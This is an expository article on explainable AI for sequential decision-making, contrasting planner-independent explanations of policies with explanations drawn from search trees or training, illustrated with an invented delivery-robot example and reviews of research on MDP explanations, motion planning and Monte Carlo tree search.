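# Explanation methods for sequential decision policies and what they omit

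## Policies, planners and the questions users ask

A policy is a rule that gives an agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, for each state the agent can be in. A warehouse robot can run on a policy, and so can a game-playing program or a system that recommends university courses. Some algorithm has to produce the policy first. It may plan with a known description of the world, search through possible futures, or learn by trial and error, and "planner" will serve as the name for it in all three cases. (Usage varies. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, notes that "planning" can mean only the methods that have an explicit model of the world.)

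People who use or build such an agent often want to know why it acts as it does. Many explanation methods work from the finished policy and a model of the environment and ignore the planner, so one method can explain agents built in very different ways. But which true facts about the agent can such an explanation no longer convey? Answering this takes a little mathematics and an example small enough to check by hand.

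### Markov decision processes

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and a reward $R(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$. The state must contain everything about the past that helps to predict the future. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 1999) points out that this is a property of the model, not of the world, because the modeller can add any relevant history to the state, though this increases the number of states.

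A policy $\pi$ then assigns an action $\pi(s)$ to each state. Its value is the total reward that the agent can expect from a given starting state:

$$V^\pi(s_0)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t R(s_t,\pi(s_t))\Big]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. You can read $\gamma$ as the chance that the process continues after each step, so a robot with $\gamma=0.9$ would break down with probability 0.1 at every move. Setting $\gamma=1$ means no discounting, which is safe when the task is sure to end.

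Nobody needs to add up whole futures to find a value. The Bellman equation breaks the sum into the reward now and the value of wherever the agent lands next:

$$V^\pi(s)=R(s,\pi(s))+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,\pi(s))\,V^\pi(s')$$

The Q-value answers a slightly different question, namely what the agent can expect if it takes some action $a$ now, perhaps not the one the policy prescribes, and follows the policy afterwards:

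$$Q^\pi(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^\pi(s')$$

An optimal policy picks, in every state, an action whose Q-value no other action beats.

There is a second route to the value, and it matters more for explanation. Khan, Poupart and Black (2009), in *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes*, use the occupancy frequency $\lambda^\pi_{s_0}(s)$, the expected (and possibly discounted) number of times that the policy visits state $s$ after starting in $s_0$. In symbols it is $\sum_t \gamma^t \Pr(s_t=s)$. Now take the definition of value and, instead of adding up rewards moment by moment, collect all the visits to the same state. Each visit to $s$ earns $R(s,\pi(s))$, so

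$$V^\pi(s_0)=\sum_{s}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\Pr(s_t=s)\Big]R(s,\pi(s))=\sum_s \lambda^\pi_{s_0}(s)\,R(s,\pi(s))$$

A policy's value is the sum of its occupancy frequencies, each multiplied by the corresponding reward. The frequency of a set of states, such as all those in which the parcel is broken, is the sum of the frequencies of its members. A state's frequency can exceed 1 if the agent keeps returning to it, so frequencies are not probabilities in general. If the agent can visit a state at most once and there is no discounting, the state's frequency equals the probability of visiting it.

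### A delivery robot

Suppose a robot has to carry a parcel across a site. At the start it chooses between an indoor corridor and the street, and several more steps follow before the trip ends. Arriving on time earns 10, damaging the parcel costs 10, and nothing else earns or costs anything. There is no discounting. (The example and its numbers are invented.)

| Route | On time | Parcel damaged | Value |
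|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 0.9 | 0.2 | 10 × 0.9 − 10 × 0.2 = 7 |
| Street | 0.6 | 0.05 | 10 × 0.6 − 10 × 0.05 = 5.5 |

The robot makes each trip once, so 0.9 and 0.2 are occupancy frequencies as well as probabilities. The total does not depend on the chance that a parcel arrives both on time and broken, which the table does not give. Call that chance $p$ for the corridor. On-time, intact deliveries have probability $0.9-p$ and a reward of 10, late and broken ones have probability $0.2-p$ and a reward of $-10$, and those both on time and broken net 0. The $p$ cancels, and the total is again 7.

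The Q-values at the start are therefore 7 for the corridor and 5.5 for the street, and the best policy takes the corridor.

### Three ways to arrive at the corridor

Value iteration needs the full model. It begins with a guess at every value, say 0, and then sweeps through the states, replacing each value with the best that one step of looking ahead can offer:

$$V_{k+1}(s)=\max_a\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_k(s')\Big]$$

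Murphy shows that when $\gamma$ is below 1, each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. The delivery robot's problem has no discounting, but its trip ends after a few steps, so a few sweeps are enough. All its rewards come at the end of the trip, so the first sweep changes only the values of the final states, the next reaches the states just before them, and eventually the start state gets its value of 7. Value iteration produces a table with a value for every state, including states that the robot could never reach from where it starts.

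Tree search instead works forward from the current state. It lays out the available actions, their possible outcomes, the actions available after those, and so on to some depth, then carries the results back up to the root. Monte Carlo tree search, which the Go program AlphaGo used, samples many continuations, samples branches that look promising more often, and keeps a visit count and an average result for each branch. The resulting search tree, if somebody saves it, includes the rejected branches. Suppose the robot's search sampled the street only twice and the parcel came late both times. The robot takes the corridor, which happens to be right, but neither the policy nor the table above would show those two unlucky samples.

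Q-learning does without a model. The agent acts, observes a reward $r$ and a next state $s'$, and nudges its estimate towards what it has just seen, with a learning rate $\eta$ that sets the size of the nudge:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\eta\big[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\big]$$

Murphy works through a case with three states in a row, a discount factor of 0.9 and a reward of 1 at the end. After the first attempt, only the last state has a Q-value of 1. On the second attempt, the state before it gets 0.9, and on the third, the first state gets 0.81. In problems too large for a table, a neural network approximates the Q-values. Saulières (2026) gives the example of Deep Q-Network in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. Training then leaves a set of network weights and, if the developers kept it, the record of experience from which the agent learned.

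A trained network might give the corridor a Q-value of 7, but the update rule never stored the 0.9 or the 0.2. A route that arrives on time with probability 0.7 and never breaks anything would also get a 7. A developer can train a belief map, a separate record of expected futures, alongside the Q-values, but ordinary Q-learning has none. So an explainer who says "0.9 on time" about this robot is quoting their own model of the environment. That model may not match the robot's training data, for example if the robot trained in a month when the corridor was unusually empty.

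All three robots take the corridor, although one computed a complete table, one looked at the street twice and one learned from experience. An explanation method that uses only the policy and the environment model, which are the same for all three, must explain them all in the same way. Whether that is a loss depends on what the user wanted to know.

### Why a sequence is harder to explain than a label

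Much early work on explainable AI dealt with classifiers. If a network labels a photograph "cat", a feature-attribution method can mark the pixels that weighed most in the decision, which is at least the right type of answer. *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* (Baier, Keane and colleagues, 2026), an overview that grew out of a 2024 seminar, argues that sequences of decisions raise problems that single decisions do not. Researchers can apply the same attribution methods to a policy network to learn which features of the state influenced an action, but not how the action serves the agent's long-term objective or how the agent expects to deal with what comes next. For the delivery robot, attribution might pick out the clock and the door sensor. But the robot takes the corridor to arrive on time, and its arrival is not an input because it lies several steps ahead.

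*Explainable Planning* (Fox, Long and Magazzeni, 2017) gives a good example from electricity supply. A planner reverses the current through a transformer early in the afternoon, although conditions at that time don't require it. It acts early because demand will peak in the evening, and by then the network will be too heavily loaded to reconfigure.

The right action can also depend on how many steps are left, even when the visible situation stays the same. Boutilier and colleagues describe an office robot that has mail waiting, a request for coffee outstanding and nothing in its hands. Delivering mail always succeeds but earns less than delivering coffee, which succeeds with probability 0.3 on each attempt. With two steps left, the robot should fetch the mail, which has a value of 1 against 0.9 for coffee. With three steps left, it should fetch coffee, which has a value of 2.43 against 2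 for mail, because it will have time for two delivery attempts. A list of the mail, the coffee request and the empty hands would be identical in both cases. If the number of remaining steps were added to the list, a good attribution method would flag it, but the user would still have to work out why an extra step favours coffee.

Khan and colleagues add that people find it hard to estimate the probability of an event several steps away, and that rewards usually express a preference between states rather than something tangible like money or time. Telling a customer that the corridor scores 7 is therefore nearly useless, even though it is true.

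Explanations also differ in what they explain. Baier and colleagues distinguish between the decision sequence, the algorithm that made the decisions, and the environment as the agent models it. Saulières sorts more than 250 papers on reinforcement learning by whether they explain the whole policy, a particular sequence of interactions, or a single action. The learning algorithm is not one of these targets, although some of the surveyed methods do look inside the network. Baier and colleagues would like planning, reinforcement learning and robotics to share their methods, and they write that every method they discuss could in principle apply in the other fields. This seems right for methods that use only a policy and a model, but it is too strong for a method that reads a search tree, because a Q-learning agent has no such tree.

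### What people ask, and who is asking

The first question on Fox and colleagues' list for planners is "Why did you do that?", which they show can have different meanings. In a long plan, the user may not see which later step the action makes possible, while in a short one the user more likely means "I would have done something else". *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds a similar ambiguity, since the user may be asking which features led to the action or why the agent didn't choose another available action. Fox and colleagues also reject "Because it got me closer to the goal" as an answer. They argue that it tells the user nothing, because a person who asks for an explanation wants knowledge that they think the system has and they lack.

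"Why not the street?" names an explicit alternative, which the literature calls a foil. In *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020) treat every other plan as the foil when a user asks only "why this plan?" Users also ask what the agent will do next, why it cannot do something, and why it is or isn't changing its plan after a surprise. They also ask what the agent is trying to do, which can't be determined from any single action. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) holds that seeing how individual actions serve the overall goal is as important for debugging an agent as seeing what immediately influences it.

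Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025), in *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, showed 100 people short videos and written reports of household robots at work and collected 1,893 questions. The largest group, at 21.4%, were requests for plain details of what the robot had done. Why-questions made up 9.8%, and only 28% of those named an alternative. Questions about future actions made up 4.3%. Participants also rated the importance of each of their questions from 1 to 5. Questions about potential problems, such as what happens if the robot drops something, rated highest at 4.01, and why-questions rated second lowest at 3.58.

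These figures are a useful corrective to a field that mostly studies why-questions, but they depend on the set-up. Questions about details made up 36% of those prompted by text and 16% of those prompted by video, so people partly asked for whatever they had not been shown. Participants also did not have to live with the robot or rely on its choices. However, the instructions asked for questions that would require the robot to explain itself and its behaviour, which should have raised the share of why-questions, yet that share was still under a tenth.

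Who asks a question matters as much as how it is worded. Chakraborti and colleagues distinguish the end user, the designer of the problem and the designer of the algorithm. For the delivery robot, an end user might be a customer with a vase to send. The customer cannot alter the policy, but *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) notes that an explanation can still help end users change their own behaviour or the agent's surroundings. The customer could pack the vase better, or ask someone to clear the street. The designer of the problem chose the rewards and wants to know whether they produce sensible behaviour. An explanation could show, for example, that the street would become the better route if the penalty for damage were more than 20 instead of 10. The designer of the algorithm wants to know whether the search examined the street properly, or whether the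 network's figure of 7 is based on decent data.

Chakraborti and colleagues assign explanations of the algorithm to its designers, and explanations based on the model of the task, which do not depend on the algorithm, to end users. This is a sensible rule of thumb, since a customer has little use for a search tree. But the household-robot questions suggest that the division is less clear. About 5.4% of them were about how the robot had decided something, and Wachowiak and colleagues note that this wording can emphasize the procedure rather than the causes. If a user asks how a robot decided how much water to give the plants, the robot might properly answer that it measured the soil moisture and compared it with a target. Perhaps many of the people who asked such questions would have been content with a good reason. But if the robot had watered by a timer, the explanation about soil moisture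 would be false, however well it justified the amount.

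## What it means for an explanation to be independent of the planner

Anyone who knows about the plant and the soil can work out whether the watering robot gave the right amount of water, but they have to look inside the robot to learn that it followed a timer.

Planner independence is therefore most clearly defined by what the explainer may look at. An explanation is planner-independent if someone can compute it without access to the algorithm that produced the policy or to the records of its search or training. In practice, an explainer may have partial access to these.

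### Degrees of access

At a minimum, an explainer has a log of what the agent did. Montese notes in *Explaining Agent Intentions* that it is hard to infer an agent's reasons from its behaviour alone, especially if the explanation has to be reliable. A log of the delivery robot's trips might show it taking the corridor every time, but the robot could be minimising delay, avoiding rain, or always turning left. There are theorems about which of these ambiguities no amount of further logging can remove.

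An explainer that has the policy and a model of the environment can work out what the agent would do in situations that no log contains, and what would follow. Khan and colleagues' minimal sufficient explanations use both. So does *PPS*, by Qian, Huang and Unhelkar, which teaches a first responder to predict a rescue drone's behaviour by showing selected examples of it. The method makes no assumption about whether the policy is optimal or where it came from, so it would work equally well on a policy from planning, reinforcement learning or hand-written rules.

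Value estimates are a borderline case because they can come from two sources. An explainer that calculates Q-values from the policy and the environment model needs no further access. But it may instead copy the agent's own estimates, which can be quite different. For example, the robot's search sampled the street only twice, and both deliveries were late. If both parcels were at least intact, the search's estimate for the street is 0, which reflects the robot's few samples, whereas the street's value under the model is 5.5.

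*Why?* (Mishra, Soni and colleagues, 2021) presents PolicyExplainer, a visual tool for people without expertise in reinforcement learning. The tool answers "why?", "why not?" and "when?" questions about a policy and displays expected future rewards alongside its answers. The paper applies it to a taxi policy computed by policy iteration, a box-stacking robot trained by approximate Q-learning and an HIV drug recommender trained as a deep Q-network. All three algorithms calculate expected future rewards while finding a policy, but for a policy made of hand-written rules, somebody would have to calculate them separately before the tool could display them.

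At the top of the scale, the explainer can read the search tree, the training record or the weights inside a network. For the robot that sampled the street twice, each additional source adds something:

| The explainer may consult | What it can then establish |
|---|---|
| A log of trips | The robot took the corridor on every recorded trip |
| The policy and an environment model | The robot would also take it on trips it has not yet made, and the corridor is worth 7 against 5.5 for the street |
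| The agent's own value estimates | The search put the street at 0 |
| The search tree | That 0 comes from two samples, both late |

"Post-hoc" and "model-agnostic" don't mean the same thing as planner-independent, though people often use them as synonyms. "Post-hoc" describes when an explanation is produced. An explanation read from the search tree after the robot has set off is post-hoc, but it depends entirely on the planner.

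"Model-agnostic" is confusing because "model" has several meanings. In machine learning, the model is the trained predictor, and a model-agnostic method treats that predictor as a black box. In planning, the model is the description of the task, and an explanation that ignores the planner usually depends heavily on that description. When Mishra and colleagues call PolicyExplainer "model-independent", they seem to mean that it works whether or not the learning algorithm builds a model of the environment.

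### Explaining the algorithm, the model or the plan

Chakraborti and colleagues use the planning sense of "model" in a division that much of the later literature has adopted or argued with. They write a planning algorithm $\mathbb{A}$ as a function that takes a problem $\Pi$ and a desired property $\tau$, such as optimality, and returns a plan or policy $\pi$:

$$\mathbb{A}:\Pi\times\tau\mapsto\pi$$

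An explanation can address any part of this formula. Algorithm-based explanations describe what $\mathbb{A}$ did, for example through an interactive display of its search tree. They also include methods that suit only one type of learning algorithm, such as extracting a finite-state machine from a recurrent neural network.

Model-based explanations refer to something in $\Pi$, and there are two kinds, depending on why the user is puzzled. Some users understand the task but can't do the calculation, and seeing the chain of effects that leads from an action to the goal may help them. Others misunderstand the task itself, as when a customer who thinks the corridor has no stairs can't understand why so many parcels break there until someone mentions the stairs.

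Plan-based explanations describe the policy $\pi$ itself, for example by summarizing a robot's route in words or grouping similar states to make a large policy readable.

Model-based and plan-based explanations do not need the planner. Chakraborti and colleagues also say that an explanation should let the user verify that the foil lacks the desired property or is no better than the actual plan. This definition matters more than their division of explanations into categories. It makes every explanation a justification, which fits awkwardly with their own algorithm-based category. A developer who learns that a search ran out of time has found out why a plan may lack a property, but has not confirmed that the plan has it.

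### The argument for ignoring the planner

Chakraborti and colleagues observe that most work on explainable planning ignores the algorithm, and they give two reasons, which make up a short argument:

1. Given a description of the task, anyone can check the merits of a policy without knowing how the planner found it.
2. End users mostly ask about merits.
3. So an explainer for end users can ignore the planner.

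As mathematics, the first premise is right. Checking a policy for optimality means comparing Q-values, and these depend only on the transition probabilities, the rewards and the policy. A policy that passes in every state is optimal even if somebody picked it out of a hat. (In a game like Go there are far too many states to check, so the explainer has to settle for estimates.)

The inequality can fail. Suppose another robot's search tries the corridor just twice and the parcel breaks both times, which happens with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The search spends the rest of its time on the street and sends the robot that way. An explainer with the environment model can usefully report that this choice gives up 1.5 points of value, but it can't find a good reason for the choice, because there isn't one. It can still give a reason that sounds good, which is that the street breaks only 5% of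 parcels while the corridor breaks 20%. A customer who heard only this would think the robot chose the street out of caution, when the choice actually resulted from an unlucky sample.

The check also depends on the accuracy of the explainer's model. If that model put the chance of damage in the corridor at 0.4 instead of 0.2, the corridor would appear to be worth 5, and the explainer would report that a robot taking it had made a mistake. It would report the same for any figure above 0.35. Sometimes no model is available, and one has to be estimated. For the taxi, Mishra and colleagues estimated one by taking every action in every state a fixed number of times and counting where each one led. This is feasible for a small simulated taxi, but hardly feasible for a robot in a building full of people.

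### Motion planning, where the planner is often the reason

The second premise is about what people ask, and the best evidence against it comes from motion planning. A motion planner computes how a robot's body and joints should move to avoid collisions, respect the robot's limits and keep a cost function low. These problems are so hard that many planners don't guarantee the best trajectory. An optimization-based planner starts from an initial trajectory and improves it, but the result may stay close to that trajectory. A sampling-based planner grows a tree of random positions until it reaches the goal, and some versions then keep refining the path until time runs out.

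In *Towards providing explanations for robot motion planning*, Brandão, Canal and colleagues list the cost, the constraints, the robot's mechanical design, the environment and the algorithm's parameters as the factors that can answer "Why trajectory A rather than B?" An explainer who knows only the planning problem can't see the algorithm's parameters.

In one of their simulations, a mobile robot has to get past a table to reach a shelf. The sampling-based planner has 10 seconds and returns a path. A hypothetical user had expected the robot to pass the table on the left and asks why it didn't. The explainer reruns the same planner with a much longer limit and stops it when it produces something close to the user's path, which takes about 30 seconds. The answer is that the time budget was too low. Without the planner, an explainer could have established that the user's path was feasible and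 what it cost, but not that another 20 seconds would have produced it. (Since the planner samples at random, the 30 seconds may well differ from run to run.)

In another simulation, an arm has to move from above a table to below it. The optimizer starts from a straight line between the two positions and fails. The explainer tries random starting guesses until one succeeds, then reports that the original guess caused the failure. A perfect description of the task would show that the movement was possible, which would make the failure more puzzling.

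For the optimization-based planner, their procedure can answer "why not B?" without referring to the planner as long as the planner's trajectory, A, is at least as good as the user's alternative, B. The procedure first checks that B is feasible, replacing it with a nearby trajectory if necessary, and then compares costs. If A has the lower cost, that is the explanation. If B does, A's merits can't explain the choice, so the explanation has to refer to the algorithm, which would have needed a starting guess closer to B.

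The researchers showed their explanations to 29 roboticists with more than a year of experience in motion planning. Median satisfaction was 6 out of 7 for each of the four explanations, compared with 4 for traditional planners' ability to explain their failures. The comparison is loose because the 4 came from a general question about the planners people already used, not from the same four problems. Satisfaction also doesn't show that anyone understood the planner better.

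These experts' written answers are more revealing than their ratings. In *How experts explain motion planner output*, Brandão, Canal and colleagues analyse what appears to be the same survey, so the two papers should probably not count as separate confirmations. When asked why planners typically fail or produce unexpected motion, the experts mostly gave examples concerning the method, such as a short time budget or a poor starting guess. When they were asked which explanations would be useful for a planner to give, many of their answers concerned the problem, such as an object being too far away or the environment too cluttered.

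This gives the second premise some support, since even developers of planners often want to hear about the task. But it also shows that what is useful to hear can differ from what caused the behaviour. One expert complained that "runtime is usually a symptom, not a cause of the problem", and three said that the explainer should have told them why the other path took longer to find. The reason could be a narrow gap beside the table. The gap is a fact about the environment, but it matters because planners that sample at random struggle with narrow passages. An optimizer with a good starting guess might go straight through, so a full explanation would need to include both the gap and the planner.

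The planner matters even more when there are many robots. Brandao, Mansouri and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability in Multi-Agent Path/Motion Planning*, interviewed four leading practitioners from warehouse automation, mining and computer games, then surveyed ten experts. A warehouse may have thousands of robots whose routes need constant replanning, so developers use fast algorithms that may not find the best solution. Participants said most real problems are like this, and the researchers conclude that explanations will most often have to refer to the algorithm.

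Suppose a warehouse robot stops to let another pass. If it stops because the company gives urgent orders priority, that reason is part of the task description, and a planner-independent explainer can find it. But some planners assign the robots priorities of their own to make the search manageable. If the robot stops because of one of these, the priority exists only in the planner, and an explainer that searches the task description won't find it.

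Participants also expected questions from engineers on the warehouse floor, who have to change settings while robots are running, and from game designers who notice characters taking silly routes. Neither group designs algorithms, so Chakraborti and colleagues' scheme would give them only model-based explanations. However, this is the experts' view of what other people need, and the researchers leave studies of the engineers and designers themselves to future work. The claim that algorithm-based explanations are the most common is also the judgement of a small group, not a count of real questions.

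### Explaining a tree search

Monte Carlo tree search raises the same difficulty in a different form, since the agent often searches afresh at each decision and has only limited time. In the standard version, the search decides which action $a$ to try next in state $s$ by picking the one with the highest score:

$$\hat Q(s,a)+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}}$$

Here $\hat Q(s,a)$ is the average result of action $a$ in state $s$ so far, $N(s)$ is the number of visits to $s$, $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the search has tried $a$ in $s$, and $c$ is a constant that sets how much the search explores. The second term grows slowly while an action goes untried, so the search will eventually return to that action, but a small search budget may run out first.

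In *Explainable Search*, Baier and Kaisers proposed making the explanation of such agents its own research field, and their next paper argued that the threefold division doesn't fit these agents. *Towards Explainable MCTS* (Baier and Kaisers, 2020) points out that the search may ignore an action for a long time merely because another did better by chance in the first few samples. Two runs of the same algorithm on the same problem can build different trees and choose different actions. An explanation drawn only from the problem would be the same for both runs, so it can't account for the difference.

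Their own explanations all draw on the search tree, which contains information about the plan (the futures the search predicts), the model (the moves it treats as legal) and the algorithm (how often it tried each move). The explainer can therefore tell a player that the search tried a move only a few times because it looked unpromising, so its estimate for that move is less certain.

Baier and Kaisers built tools of this kind for two board games, Connect Four and Breakthrough. A player can ask why the program recommends a move, why it doesn't recommend another, and what it would do further down the tree. The player can also make the search take more samples of a move they think it has neglected, and the program then reports whether its recommendation has changed. This directly tests a causal claim, because if more samples change the recommendation, the shortage of samples was part of the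 reason for the original choice. When they described the tools, Baier and Kaisers had not yet tried them on users.

For very large trees, Bustin and Goldman (2024), in *Structure and Reduction of MCTS for Explainable-AI*, summarize the shape of the search in a number. At each node they turn the visit counts into proportions $p_j$ and calculate the entropy, which measures how evenly the search spread its visits, then add the entropies of the branches below:

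$$H=-\sum_j p_j\log_2 p_j+\sum_j p_j H_j$$

where $H_j$ is the entropy of the branch that follows action $j$. If the delivery robot's search had divided its visits equally between corridor and street, the first sum would be 1 bit. With 98 visits to one and 2 to the other, it is about 0.14 bits. A low figure means that the search settled on one option, which neither the policy nor the environment model could reveal. It doesn't mean that the search was right. The robot that correctly takes the corridor after two late trips on the street and the robot that wrongly takes the street after two breakages in the corridor could both score 0.14.

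Other methods draw additional data from the search. *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements* (Kowalski, Winands and colleagues, 2025) uses the extra data that common improvements to the algorithm generate. The method needs no game-specific knowledge, so it can be applied to different games, but not to an agent that doesn't search. *Enabling MCTS explainability* (An, Baier and colleagues, 2024) translates a user's requirements into logic and checks them against the states and actions that the search went through. In a survey of 82 people, participants preferred the resulting explanations to the baselines, but this doesn't show whether they understood the search any better.

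Even an explainer with access to the whole search tree can end up justifying a decision instead of reporting how it was made. *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses a language model to answer questions from recorded searches and extends the tree when the record holds too little evidence. Extending the tree should give better answers about whether an action was good. But the new branches are added after the agent has decided, so they can't be part of why it chose that action.

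### Justifying a decision and reporting its cause

Even if a user asks only about an action's merits, an explanation can safely ignore the planner only if those merits influenced the choice.

Of the three robots that take the corridor, the one using value iteration computed values of 7 and 5.5 and picked the larger, so "the corridor is worth more" both justifies its choice and describes how it chose. That sentence also fairly describes how the Q-learning robot chose, if its estimates are close to those figures. "It arrives on time 90% of the time" justifies the Q-learning robot's choice but doesn't describe how the robot made it, because Q-learning never stored the 0.9. For the robot that sampled the street twice, "the corridor is worth more" is true, and its search did reach that conclusion, but from evidence that doesn't support it.

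One way to tell a cause from a justification is to change the supposed reason and see whether the action changes. Suppose the company raises the penalty for a damaged parcel from 10 to 25. The corridor is now worth 4 and the street 4.75. Value iteration will switch to the street as soon as someone reruns it, and Q-learning should do the same after enough new experience. A search that samples the street only twice has a 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 chance of drawing two late deliveries again, in which case it may well stay with the corridor.

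The argument for independence therefore also needs the premise that the planner reliably finds the best policy. If it does, and the explainer's model matches the planner's, the merits of the options determine what the agent does, regardless of how the planner searches. A justification is then also a good, though coarse, causal explanation. If the planner is unreliable, a justification can still be true and useful, but the explainer shouldn't present it as the reason the agent acted.

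### What portability buys

An explainer that doesn't need access to the planner can serve many systems, so it keeps working when a company replaces its planner. Mishra and colleagues contrast PolicyExplainer with earlier visual debugging tools. One of these had a view that supported only Atari games, and another worked only with recurrent neural networks. Those tools show more of what goes on inside an agent, but a developer who changes the type of network may need a different tool.

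Portability also lets people compare policies from different planners. A company choosing between two makers' delivery robots can run both policies through the same environment model and compare how often each delivers on time and how often each breaks something. It couldn't usefully compare one robot's search tree with the other's network weights. Neither maker would have to disclose how it built its robot.

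An explainer that doesn't rely on the planner can also catch the planner's mistakes. For the robot that took the street after two breakages in the corridor, an explainer with access only to the search tree would accurately tell the customer that the corridor had scored poorly in the search. Showing that the score was wrong would require an independent model of the site.

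## Reasons and causes for a single decision

An explainer with its own model of the site can do more than report that the corridor is worth 7 and the street 5.5. It can identify the outcomes that account for the difference, the features of the situation that determined the choice, or the changes in rewards and probabilities that would have made the robot choose the other route. All of these are reasons in ordinary speech. Researchers have defined each exactly, and the differences between the definitions are clearest when the robot makes a mistake.

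### The fewest outcomes that prove an action best

Khan and colleagues build their minimal sufficient explanations from the formula that writes a policy's value as a sum of occupancy frequencies multiplied by rewards. Each product in that sum is a term. A set of terms $E$ is sufficient if it proves the chosen action optimal even when every omitted outcome earns the worst reward it could. It is minimal if no smaller set would do. The value that the set guarantees is

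$$V_E=\sum_{i\in E}\lambda_i r_i+\sum_{j\notin E}\lambda_j r^{\min}_j$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the frequency of outcome $i$ after the chosen action, $r_i$ is its reward, and $r^{\min}_j$ is the lowest reward that an outcome of that kind can bring. The set is sufficient if $V_E$ is greater than $Q(s_0,a)$ for every other action $a$.

With one term for every state, a large problem would have millions of them. The method therefore groups all the states that earn the same reward, and if the reward has several separate parts, each part gets its own terms and its own worst case. The delivery robot's reward has two parts, since punctuality earns 10 or 0 and the parcel's condition costs 0 or 10. Nothing is earned or lost before the end of the trip, so it is enough to count how trips end. For the corridor there are four terms:

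| Outcome | Frequency | Reward | Worst reward of its kind | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On time | 0.9 | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Undamaged | 0.8 | 0 | −10 | 8 |
| Late | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Damaged | 0.2 | −10 | −10 | 0 |

Including a term in the explanation raises the guaranteed value by the term's gain, $\lambda(r-r^{\min})$. With no terms, the explainer has to assume that every parcel arrives late and broken, which is worth −10. "On time" raises the guarantee by 9, but only to −1, because every parcel might still be broken. Adding "undamaged" raises it to 7, which is more than the street's 5.5. "Undamaged" alone would guarantee only −2, so the explanation needs both terms.

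The algorithm has five steps:

1. For each value of each part of the reward, collect the states that earn it.
2. Calculate how often the policy visits those states, by solving $\lambda(s')=\delta(s',s_0)+\gamma\sum_s P(s'\mid s,\pi(s))\,\lambda(s)$, where $\delta$ is 1 for the starting state and 0 for all others.
3. Calculate the gain of each term.
4. Add terms in order of gain, largest first, until the guaranteed value beats every other action.
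5. Put each chosen term into a ready-made sentence.

No set smaller than the one step 4 finds is sufficient. Gains add up, so the $k$ largest give the highest guarantee that any $k$ terms could, and if they fall short, so does every other set of that size.

The sentences in step 5 have three forms. If the chosen action reaches an outcome much more or much less often than any other action, the sentence singles it out. The researchers defined "much more" as at least twice the next highest frequency. If the action has the highest or lowest frequency by a smaller margin, the sentence says that this is as high or as low as any other action. If the action falls in between, the sentence gives only the frequency. The customer would therefore read that the corridor gets the parcel there on time about 0.9 times, which is as high as any other action, and undamaged about 0.8 times, which is as low as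 any other action. The first sentence understates the corridor's lead of 0.9 to 0.6. The second seems to favor the street, but omits that the street delivers 0.95 of its parcels undamaged. Neither sentence includes the 5.5 that the terms have to beat, so the customer gets only parts of the proof. With more routes to compare, a sentence might give only the frequency. Khan and colleagues suggest that a frequency alone implies that other actions do better or worse on that outcome, but a customer seems unlikely to notice this.

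For the robot whose search sent it down the street after two unlucky breakages in the corridor, one of the ready-made sentences would make the choice look good, because the street delivers parcels undamaged more often than the corridor. The sufficiency test rules that sentence out as an explanation. Even with all its terms included, the street guarantees only 5.5, and it would have to beat 7. The algorithm therefore finds no explanation, which is an advantage over methods that always produce a favorable one. The designer learns that the action isn't optimal under the model, but learns nothing about the two breakages.

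Multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding the same constant to each, leaves the explanation unchanged. This should help with debugging, because a designer who sees a new explanation knows that something more substantial in the model has changed. However, the change may involve something the robot will never encounter. Suppose the designer adds a third possible condition, "parcel lost", with a penalty of 100 and a probability of zero on both routes. The corridor is still worth 7 and the street 5.5, but the worst case for the parcel's condition is now −100, and the gains become 80 for "undamaged", 18 for "damaged" and 9 for "on time". The two largest gains guarantee only −2, which is less than the street's value, so the explanation needs all three terms.

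In practice the explanations were short. One test problem was a system that prompts people with dementia while they wash their hands, with explanations meant for their caregivers. It had 19 possible terms, and none of 382 random starting states needed more than 6. The other was a system that recommends university courses. It had 117.4 million states but only four possible terms, and of the 182 states tested, 134 needed one term and the rest needed two. Explanations for course recommendations were longer when the best and second-best choices were closer in value. The second-best choice was worth on average 46% as much as the best where one term was enough, and 81% where two were necessary.

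A short explanation can still be hard to understand. One handwashing explanation included the claim that doing nothing now would lead to a state without a prompt "about 12.71 times". With a discount factor of 0.95 over 100 steps, the discounted visits to all states add up to only about 19.9, so 12.71 is nearly two thirds of the total, which a caregiver could hardly guess.

### Course advice for 37 students

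Khan and colleagues tested the course explanations with computer science students at the University of Waterloo. The model's transition probabilities came from the records of 14,000 undergraduates, and its reward covered only degree requirements. Each of the 37 students saw five recommendations, three with computed explanations and two with explanations from human advisers.

In 65 of 111 responses (59%), students said they could understand the computed explanation without any other information. In 26 responses they disagreed with the recommendation at first, and in 9 of those the explanation changed their minds. Most students (21 of 37) found the adviser's and computed explanations together most convincing, while 32% preferred the adviser's alone and 11% the computed one alone.

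The nine reversals are hard to interpret. Every recommendation came with an explanation, so some students might have changed their minds without one. A change of mind is also not an improvement if the recommendation ignored something the student cared about. In 69% of responses students wanted more information, and when asked what was missing, they mostly wanted the model to consider their interests, their career plans and the difficulty of the courses. Most of those who still disagreed did so because of a factor like these, and no explanation of the existing model could have persuaded them.

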